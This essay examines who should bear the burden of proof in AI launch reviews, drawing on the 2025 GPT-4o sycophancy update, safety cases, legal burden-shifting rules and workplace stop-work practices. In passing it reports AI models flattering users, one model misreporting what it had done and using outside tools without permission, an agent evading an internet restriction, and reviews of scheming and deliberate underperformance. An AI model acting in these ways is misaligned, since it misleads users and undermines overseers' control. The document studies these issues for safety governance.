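None of this would have helped the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt off. OpenAI published the policy on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out that update. OpenAI tracks a danger under the policy only if it is plausible, measurable, severe (meaning mass casualties or enormous economic damage), newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy fails the severity test and probably the newness test. In the same revision, OpenAI took persuasion off the list because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and because the company thought many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules of conduct for models and its monitoring of misuse.

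It makes some sense to keep the list short, because reviewers who had to write a full report on every change of tone would have less time for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. But leaving a fault off the list puts the burden of proof on objectors. An update that passes its tests goes out unless someone who dislikes its behaviour talks the company out of releasing it. OpenAI later promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch, which covers such faults, but the promise is too vague to clearly shift the burden to the company.

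A list also lags behind what models can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Nobody had to predict the failures, because they appeared while few people were using the model. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve developer policies close to zero for commitments to identify unknown risks.

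### A safety case for the GPT-4o update

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it can cover faults that nobody has listed. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to aviation, defence and railways. The launch side states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step might fail. A defeater can show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence does not support it.

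OpenAI wrote no such document for the April 2025 update. Suppose it had written one with the main claim "In ordinary use of ChatGPT, this update will not flatter users into harmful decisions more often than the version it replaces." The argument might have had four steps, with the first three supporting the claim directly and the fourth limiting the damage if they were wrong.

| Step | Evidence the company had | Possible defeater |
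|---|---|---|
| None of the training changes encourages flattery | Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately | The changes may act differently in combination |
| The update endorses bad plans no more often than the old version | Good offline evaluations and A/B ratings | No test measured endorsement of bad plans, and users may like it |
| Experienced staff found no serious fault | Expert testing | Some testers said that the model felt off |
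| The company would notice a mistake and undo it in time | Users complain, and a rollback takes about a day | Only blatant faults draw complaints, and nobody was searching conversations for signs of distress |

To challenge the second row, a tester only has to point out that reviewers cannot tell from thumbs-up ratings whether the model endorses bad plans. She does not have to show that the update will hurt anyone or explain why its tone bothers her. Her objection leaves the step without support, and the claim fails until the launch side supplies some.

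The launch side could do so with a targeted test. Suppose staff write 400 prompts in which a user describes a reckless plan, and both versions answer them. If the old version endorses the plan 20 times and the new one 60 times, a rise from 5% to 15%, the claim is defeated and the testers' unease had a cause. Suppose instead that the new version endorses the plan 22 times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 2.6 percentage points better to 3.6 points worse. If the reviewers had agreed beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 5 points, the step now has support.

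The tester may still object that each prompt was a single message, while flattery often builds up over a long conversation. That is also a fair defeater, and there will always be another. Safety engineers deal with this by recording the remaining doubts, estimating the risk they carry, and having a named person accept that risk. The chair can then release the update and record the doubt about long conversations. In April 2025 the testers' doubts remained unexplained, and nobody had to say in writing why that was acceptable.

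The form makes it easier to object, but it does not change who judges the objection. A chief executive can still look at the second row, decide that A/B ratings are good enough, and launch, though he would know which step he was taking on trust.

### Outside review and the critics

Few real safety cases for AI models are public. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. According to its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

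In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to defeat that argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural wish to show that it was.

They cited two accidents to argue against the first half. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, an ordinary change got past ordinary controls without any stealth, which suggests that a badly behaved model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth.

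The point is good, but the examples support it less than the reviewers imply. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss is below that threshold. CrowdStrike's is above it, but Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a day of crashed computers may not qualify. The disagreement is partly about what the claim meant, which the launch side should have settled before the review.

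On the second half, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim the argument needed, that the model would lack the same abilities in real use. The model might have underperformed on purpose, or might have done better with tools and a longer memory. The reviewers also could not tell where the company meant to use the model, because "internal deployment" might have covered a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

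Some of the gaps may be only in what Google DeepMind published. The reviewers had little contact with the company and saw none of its unpublished analysis. They could not establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also praised it as unusually explicit for the industry, and outsiders can find the weak steps in an argument only if it is explicit.

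Safety engineers have a more basic complaint about how AI developers use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in industries such as aerospace, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write about a document produced once the model is finished, to justify releasing it. In practice, the developer uses such a document to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They observe that an aircraft engine is safe because its designers made decisions to reduce the danger, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

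This complaint applies to the burden of proof. If the launch side can meet its burden by reporting that it looked for harm and found none, the review again comes close to requiring proof of harm, except that the launch side does the looking. The outcome then depends on how thorough the search is, which the launch side also controls.

AI developers can't copy the aerospace method in full, because they can't yet predict a model's behavior from its training. OpenAI could only tentatively explain the GPT-4o update after the fact. But a safety case that began with the design would still have helped in April 2025. When staff decided to train on users' thumbs-up ratings, somebody would have had to write down the obvious hazard, that people reward flattery, and say how the company would detect it.

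A safety case can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. They attribute a similar worry to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should focus on gathering evidence. His worry is reasonable for a team that starts from the conclusion "safe to launch". But a team that gathers evidence without an argument to test it against may miss the problem. OpenAI had plenty of evidence about the GPT-4o update, but very little of it was relevant to what was wrong.

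Two of Google DeepMind's reviewers and other colleagues took up the same problem in a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They worry that developers under time pressure, helped by AI systems that write fluent documents, will produce safety cases that nobody in the company really understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a small safety case arguing that she understands the decision well enough. It would be supported by tests of whether she can explain it, predict from it and revise it, and would list what she does not grasp. The method also uses unease to find defeaters, so a tester who can say only that something is off can prompt a search for the weak step without her feeling having to count as proof. So far the group has worked through the method only on paper, with a fictional robotics company as its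 main example, and nobody has taken the tests.

OpenAI became a public supporter of safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This would place the duty earlier than any launch review, which makes sense if a model can do damage during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

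According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines say that developers should set thresholds that block a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested, store records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which meant slower releases. It also said its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 policy, the group assessed every release the policy covered. The new wording may just be loose, but if the review has become optional, the launch side no longer has to convince the group.

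### The release that did not happen

On 28 September 2026, the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of the public detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

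By this account, the developer's own tests stopped the launch, and neither fault falls under the cyber, biological or self-improvement dangers that OpenAI's policy tracked in 2025. The decision is the best public evidence that OpenAI will require proof of safety for ordinary behaviour.

How much this case counts depends on things OpenAI has not disclosed. It has not published the scores or said whether it set a pass mark before seeing them. If it did, the launch side failed a test it had agreed to. If executives instead looked at the scores and decided the drop was too large, the same drop might pass next time. The public also doesn't know who made the decision, whether the advisory group saw the case, or whether anyone argued for launching. The *New York Times* credits security concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, while Jain described test results. Both accounts can be true if the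 researchers' concerns led to the tests, or the tests to the concerns.

Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business. By thezvi's summary, he said the company wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. A developer doesn't need a safety rule to drop a product its customers would dislike. The GPT-4o testers faced a harder case, because customers preferred the update.

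The timing also made a hold easier than usual. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers already had a strong recent model. OpenAI had just paused the training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access, though it said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate matter. But thezvi thought that Anthropic's newest model had put Anthropic in a strong position, which would make waiting more expensive for OpenAI. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release but hoped to train the same underlying model further, so it may still be able to use much of what it invested in.

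OpenAI's earlier releases make the decision harder to interpret. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it had got worse on emotional reliance and mental health, and GPT-5.5 even though it seemed to make up facts more often. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra's decline was much larger, or perhaps a model that exceeds its instructions looked more alarming after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much worse than its predecessor a model can be on each kind of behaviour before the company holds it back.

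## Shifting the burden once a credible objection is made

Requiring proof of safety works best when a developer has foreseen a danger and set a pass mark for it, but many objections to ordinary updates concern faults that nobody foresaw. Developers would release very little if they had to rule out every such fault, but requiring objectors to prove the faults they suspect would keep letting through problems like the flattery in GPT-4o.

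A burden shift falls between requiring objectors to prove harm and requiring the launch side to prove safety. A launch goes ahead by default unless someone raises a credible objection, which takes only modest evidence. The launch side must then answer that objection before release, but doesn't have to show that the model is safe in every other way. How well this works depends on how much evidence the objector needs and what counts as an answer. Two American legal rules share this outline but treat the answer very differently.

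### California's fair argument test

California law requires public agencies to consider a project's effects on the environment before approving it. If these may be significant, the agency must prepare an environmental impact report, a long study that the public can comment on. Otherwise it can issue a much shorter declaration that the project will do no significant harm.

The test for when an agency must write the full report comes from *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*, a 1974 California Supreme Court case about the city's decision to let Occidental Petroleum drill two test oil wells without one. Under the California Code of Regulations, an agency that receives a "fair argument" that a project may have a significant effect must prepare the report, even if it also has substantial evidence that the project will not. "May" means a reasonable possibility, according to the California Court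 of Appeal's *Protect Niles v. City of Fremont* (2018). In that case, the court found a fair argument that a development's traffic would be a significant problem, even though a professional study had found that the effect on traffic would stay below thresholds the city had set in advance.

Favourable evidence therefore doesn't remove the duty to investigate. Judges don't defer to the agency either. According to *Georgetown Preservation Society v. County of El Dorado* (2018), they can uphold a decision to skip the report only if there is "no credible evidence to the contrary".

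An objector still has to bring facts. The definition in *Cal. Code Regs. Tit. 14, § 15384 Substantial Evidence* (2023) excludes speculation and unsubstantiated opinion, and expert credentials don't make up for missing support. CEQA Developments' *First District Affirms Judgment Upholding MND for Rural Sonoma County Winery Project* (2019) describes a case in which a winery's opponents relied on expert opinion about erosion and groundwater. The court found the opinion unsubstantiated, and the county won. The law firm RWG Law describes another case, in which local residents, two retired firefighters and a lawyer warned that building a bridge would put people at risk. The court rejected their warnings as guesses by non-experts.

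In the Georgetown case, however, residents of a Gold Rush town objected to the look of a proposed chain store, and the court accepted their evidence because judging appearance takes no training. A tester who reports that a model gushes at users is in a similar position, since anyone can read the transcript and check. If she predicts how many users will be harmed, her position is closer to that of the firefighters.

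The fair argument test determines only whether the agency must investigate. Once the agency has the report, it can approve a project that will do significant harm if it explains in writing why the benefits justify approval.

### McDonnell Douglas v. Green

The US Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) shifts less of the burden. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a mechanic and civil rights activist, and turned him down when he applied to be rehired. According to Coffield Law's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green*, the company said it rejected him for illegally obstructing traffic, not because of his race. An employee in this position, much like an objector in a launch review, has to make a case when the other side holds most of the evidence.

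The US Supreme Court summarised the procedure in 1981. The employee must first establish a basic case of discrimination, for example by showing that he was qualified for an open job and the employer rejected him. A federal court in Connecticut called this burden "by design, minimal" in a 2025 ruling included in Syfert, a collection of case citations. The employer must then clearly explain a legitimate reason for its decision, but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true. After that, the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext. The employee therefore bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and only the burden of production shifts temporarily to the employer.

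If OpenAI had used this rule in April 2025, the testers' unease would have obliged the launch side to give a reason for launching anyway, and "users in the A/B test liked it" would have been good enough. The burden would then have returned to the testers, who would have had to show what was wrong with that reason. Under California's rule, the A/B result would not have been enough, and the launch side would have had to examine the behaviour that bothered the testers.

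California's rule is the better model when somebody can design a test for the fault within days. But it is burdensome if the test is hard to build or the fault would be trivial, and then it may be better to ask only for a written reason. The last step of McDonnell Douglas is also useful by itself, because a chair can ask whether the reason given for launching is relevant to the objection.

### Stopping work without proof

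Some workplaces let a person stop a job before anyone has tested her concern. Ontario gives most workers a legal right to refuse dangerous work. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes two stages. In the first, a worker needs only a "reason to believe" that equipment or conditions are likely to endanger someone, and the employer must investigate at once with the worker present. If they can't agree, and the worker still has reasonable grounds for concern, a government inspector investigates and decides in writing. Meanwhile, the employer may offer the job to a second worker, but must tell that person that a colleague refused it and why. Employers may not punish a worker for a lawful refusal.

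Ontario has a stricter rule for stopping work for everybody. Two trained members of the workplace safety committee, one representing the workers and one representing management, must usually agree that there is a breach of the law and a danger that needs immediate action.

Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* reports that the labour ministry received 266 notices of refusals between March and May 2020 and had upheld one that related to COVID-19. These figures may make false alarms seem more common than they were, because some of the notices may have concerned other hazards and the ministry hears only about disputes that employer and worker failed to settle. A ministry spokesperson said that employers and workers often settle them without an order.

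Many companies also give staff "stop-work authority", standing permission to stop any task that looks unsafe. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees said they feared retaliation for using it. According to SHRM, a human resources association, workers who don't use it cite being new to a crew or having colleagues who say they have always done it this way.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was routine. One author spent three months at an Australian water company, riding along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools, more people or more time. They told the dispatcher what the job needed, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. Safety checklists required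 crews to stop if they could not meet a condition, but this led to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor. In most other cases, stopping would have achieved nothing because the next crew would have faced the same conditions.

The study is small, and the crews mostly stopped for practical reasons that they did not think of as safety concerns. That may be why stopping was easy, since a crew that handed back a job wasn't accusing anyone and the job still got done.

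### Two challenges, then action

Pilots and hospital staff use a "two-challenge rule" to decide when a junior person should stop asking. In aviation, a copilot who has twice called out a deviation without getting an adequate response takes the controls. Flying's *The Human Factor* traces the rule to research and accidents showing that about 25% of copilots would let a captain continue a radically unstable approach if it wasn't obvious that the captain was incapacitated. Under the rule, the lack of an adequate response is enough reason to take over, even if the copilot doesn't know what is wrong with the captain.

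Medicine has a milder version of this shift. According to *Tool*, training material from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a team member should voice a concern at least twice, and the person who receives it must acknowledge it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the team member goes to a supervisor and then further up the chain of command. The agency advises staff to use the rule only when someone may be at high risk.

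The evidence that such rules work is mixed. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer-ward staff, cites an experiment in which anaesthesia residents who learned the two-challenge rule questioned other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. But *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* reports a randomised trial in which a 50-minute workshop on speaking up made no significant difference to practising anaesthetists. The two groups had 35 and 36 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue, which assertiveness training can't remove.

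The results from real flights are more discouraging. Airlines set numerical limits for a safe approach, such as speed and rate of descent, and pilots who exceed them below a certain height should abandon the landing and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, that would be about 400 unstable ones and 12 go-arounds.

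These pilots had a clear limit, the authority to stop and usually a colleague beside them. Some may have judged correctly that they could land, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* notes that go-arounds carry their own risks. Even so, a developer that gives people a written right to object should expect them to use it too rarely. The water crews stopped readily because they had little to lose by stopping.

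### A procedure for an AI launch review

A developer could combine California's low threshold with Ontario's two stages as follows.

1. Before anyone sees the test scores, the chair asks every tester to write down any doubts.
2. A tester who has a doubt but no examples gets one working day, and a colleague's help, to look for some.
3. Someone outside the launch side decides whether the objection is credible. It is credible if it describes a specific behaviour, includes at least one transcript or other fact, and gives a reason why the behaviour could hurt users or break the developer's own rules. It needs no estimate of how often the fault occurs. Good results on tests that did not measure the behaviour do not count against it.
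4. A credible objection starts a hold of five working days.
5. The objector and the launch side choose a test together, and write down beforehand which result would clear the update. The launch side provides the staff. If the two sides can't agree within a day, the person who will make the final decision chooses the test.
6. A senior person who does not answer for the launch decides. If the update passes, it ships. If it fails, the developer fixes or drops it. If the result is unclear, or nobody has run the test, the update ships only if the decider signs a statement that names the objection and explains why launching is still right.
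7. Three months later, someone who took no part checks what happened and records whether the objector was right.

The second step covers testers who can say only that a model feels off. Under California's definition, that would be unsubstantiated opinion, and the launch side could ignore it. But OpenAI employed its expert testers partly for their judgment and taste, and wrote afterwards that they "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements. An objection can also be vague more because of the speaker's rank than because the evidence is weak. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician deliberately made errors during a simulated emergency, and lower-ranking participants mostly challenged the errors indirectly. A chair who takes such a hint literally may miss a warning the speaker thought was clear.

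The first step gives people a set time to object. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* reports that after operating teams introduced a structured briefing during surgery, scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses found it easier to speak up. Surgical residents, who already rated it as easy, reported no change. The study compared people's own ratings from before and after the change, so it doesn't show that they spoke up more.

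The sixth step can't stop a determined chief executive from overruling anyone in the company, but it can make him do so under his own name, in writing, and in response to a particular concern. The signed statement should also include the decision-maker's estimates of how likely harm is and how bad each mistake would be, because those estimates determine how much doubt is acceptable.

### The GPT-4o update under this procedure

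OpenAI began its rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025. Suppose the testers had raised their doubts on Monday 21 April and spent Tuesday looking for examples. If the *New York Times* is right that they thought the model was too eager to validate users, they would probably have found examples quickly. Had a reviewer accepted the objection on Wednesday, the hold would have run until 30 April.

The two sides then write 150 conversations, each several turns long, in which a user describes a weak plan, a grievance or a rash decision. They run these on the update, the version then in use (GG) and an older version that nobody had complained about. They include the older version because GG was itself sycophantic, so an update could look acceptable beside it. Staff grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. Grading all 450 conversations at five minutes each takes about 38 hours, or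 roughly one person's working week.

Nobody can know what the test would have shown. Ordinary users noticed the flattery within days, which suggests that graders looking for it would have found it too. If so, OpenAI would have lost six days and perhaps two weeks of staff time. In reality, it had launched, patched and mostly withdrawn the update by 29 April, one day before the imagined hold would have ended.

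The procedure could also have failed. If the testers had found no examples on Tuesday, the update would have gone out on schedule. The test might have used the wrong kind of conversation, or an executive might have signed an override because users liked the update. An override would at least have given OpenAI a written record that it was launching a model its testers thought too flattering, and someone might have hesitated to sign it.

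### An objection that proves mistaken

In the imagined launch review, the tester who played a patient wanting to stop a prescribed drug would also get the launch put on hold. She had three bad conversations in forty, compared with one for the old version, and the difference may be chance. But her objection is credible because she has transcripts of a specific behaviour that could obviously hurt someone.

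She and a few colleagues spend 100 hours running 300 conversations on each version. The old version encourages the patient to stop in 8 conversations and the new one in 9. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.3 percentage points in the update's favour to 3.0 points against it. That rules out a rise of 5 points, the size of the difference she first saw. She was wrong that the update was worse, and it ships a week late.

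The developer has spent 100 hours of work, and its users have waited a week for slightly better answers. The developer has also learned that both versions give dangerous encouragement in about 3% of such conversations, so the fault was already in the product people were using. Not every mistaken objection will uncover a fault like this, and the developer shouldn't count on that benefit when it estimates how much work and delay the rule will cause.

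A hold is about as disruptive when the objector is wrong as when she is right, and nobody can tell which beforehand. How much the rule disrupts releases therefore depends mainly on how often objections trigger a hold. Under the invented rates used earlier, testers would flag one update in eight. A developer that releases five major updates a year would hold one about every nineteen months, and about three in four holds would be unnecessary. If ten people could each object independently, and each wrongly flagged one harmless update in ten, holds would happen about three times a year. A five-day delay each time is still acceptable for most updates, provided that a single hold covers all open objections to an update.

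### Gaming and fatigue

A low threshold for objections invites people to object for reasons other than preventing harm. Manhattan Beach, California, banned plastic bags from shops in 2008. A coalition of bag makers and distributors sued, arguing that shoppers would switch to paper bags, which also harm the environment. An appeal court agreed in 2010 that the city had to write an environmental report first. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011, three years after the city adopted the ban. A rival team in a company could use a hold on a launch in the same way.

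Ontario penalizes safety committee members who use their power to stop work recklessly or in bad faith, but not those who make honest mistakes. Anyone with reasonable grounds can complain to the labour board, which can remove the member's certification. The same applies to a member who recklessly fails to use the power. A developer could adopt both rules, so that a reviewer who recklessly lets a launch proceed despite a serious objection is also held accountable.

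The launch side can also cheat. It can schedule the review for the day before release, when a hold is most embarrassing, or look for a friendlier tester. Ontario's rule that a second worker must be told about the first refusal would help discourage the latter, but a tester who knows of the objection can no longer give an independent opinion. The developer should get the second opinion first, then tell the tester about the objection before anyone uses that opinion to approve the release.

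Those who favor a launch could also argue that an update is too small for review. California exempts some small building projects from review unless unusual circumstances make a significant effect reasonably possible. In 2015 the California Supreme Court held that the possibility of such an effect is not in itself an unusual circumstance, so an objection alone does not defeat the exemption. An AI developer would have trouble telling which updates are small enough to exempt. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards listed among its lessons that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

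Fatigue is harder to prevent. Reviewers who see that three in four holds uncover no fault may start to reject objections out of habit, and testers whose objections fail may stop making them. The record from the seventh step can help with both problems if it lists the number of these holds alongside the faults that the others caught. Managers should not judge a tester by one failed objection, because someone who never raises a false alarm is probably also keeping quiet about real faults.

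### When time runs out

A hold with a fixed end gives the launch side a reason to go slowly, unless the rules say what happens at the end. American drug law before 1962 shows the danger, because an application took effect after 60 days if the regulator did nothing. In the procedure above, an update with an unanswered objection can't ship until someone signs. Objectors can also cause delay, by rejecting every proposed test or raising a new concern whenever the last one fails. To limit this, the decider can choose the test, and a new objection should require new evidence.

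If a rival releases a better model during the hold, competitive pressure may lead the decider to sign an override she would have refused a week earlier. A developer can reduce that pressure by releasing updates on a regular schedule, so that an update that misses one Thursday goes out the next, much as the water crews could leave a job to the following crew. A five-day hold is also a smaller commitment than the open-ended pause that Anthropic declined to make alone, so a company could adopt it without waiting for its competitors. If overrides become routine, the signed statements will at least show it.

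A burden shift still relies on someone noticing the fault. If no tester has a doubt, the launch goes ahead, just as it would under proof of harm. Shifting the burden is therefore a poor rule for dangers testers can't detect by using a model, such as help with a biological weapon, and for releases the developer can't reverse. One company may well need all three rules for different releases.

| | Proof of harm | Proof of safety | Burden shift |
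|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Launch | Hold | Launch, unless someone raises a credible objection. Then hold until the launch side answers it or a named person overrides it |
| Standard | The objector shows that harm is likely, or even certain | The launch side shows that the risk is low enough for the stated use | The objector shows a reasonable possibility. The launch side then meets a pass mark for that concern |
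| Who pays for tests | The objector, often without the staff or data | The launch side, for every release | The launch side, only for concerns that someone has raised |
| Typical error | Launching with rare or unmeasured faults | Holding back harmless and useful releases | Short, needless holds, and faults that nobody noticed |
| Suitable releases | Urgent security fixes, and reversible changes whose worst likely fault is mild | Models that might help cause a catastrophe, and models whose weights the developer will publish | Ordinary updates to widely used products that the developer can withdraw |
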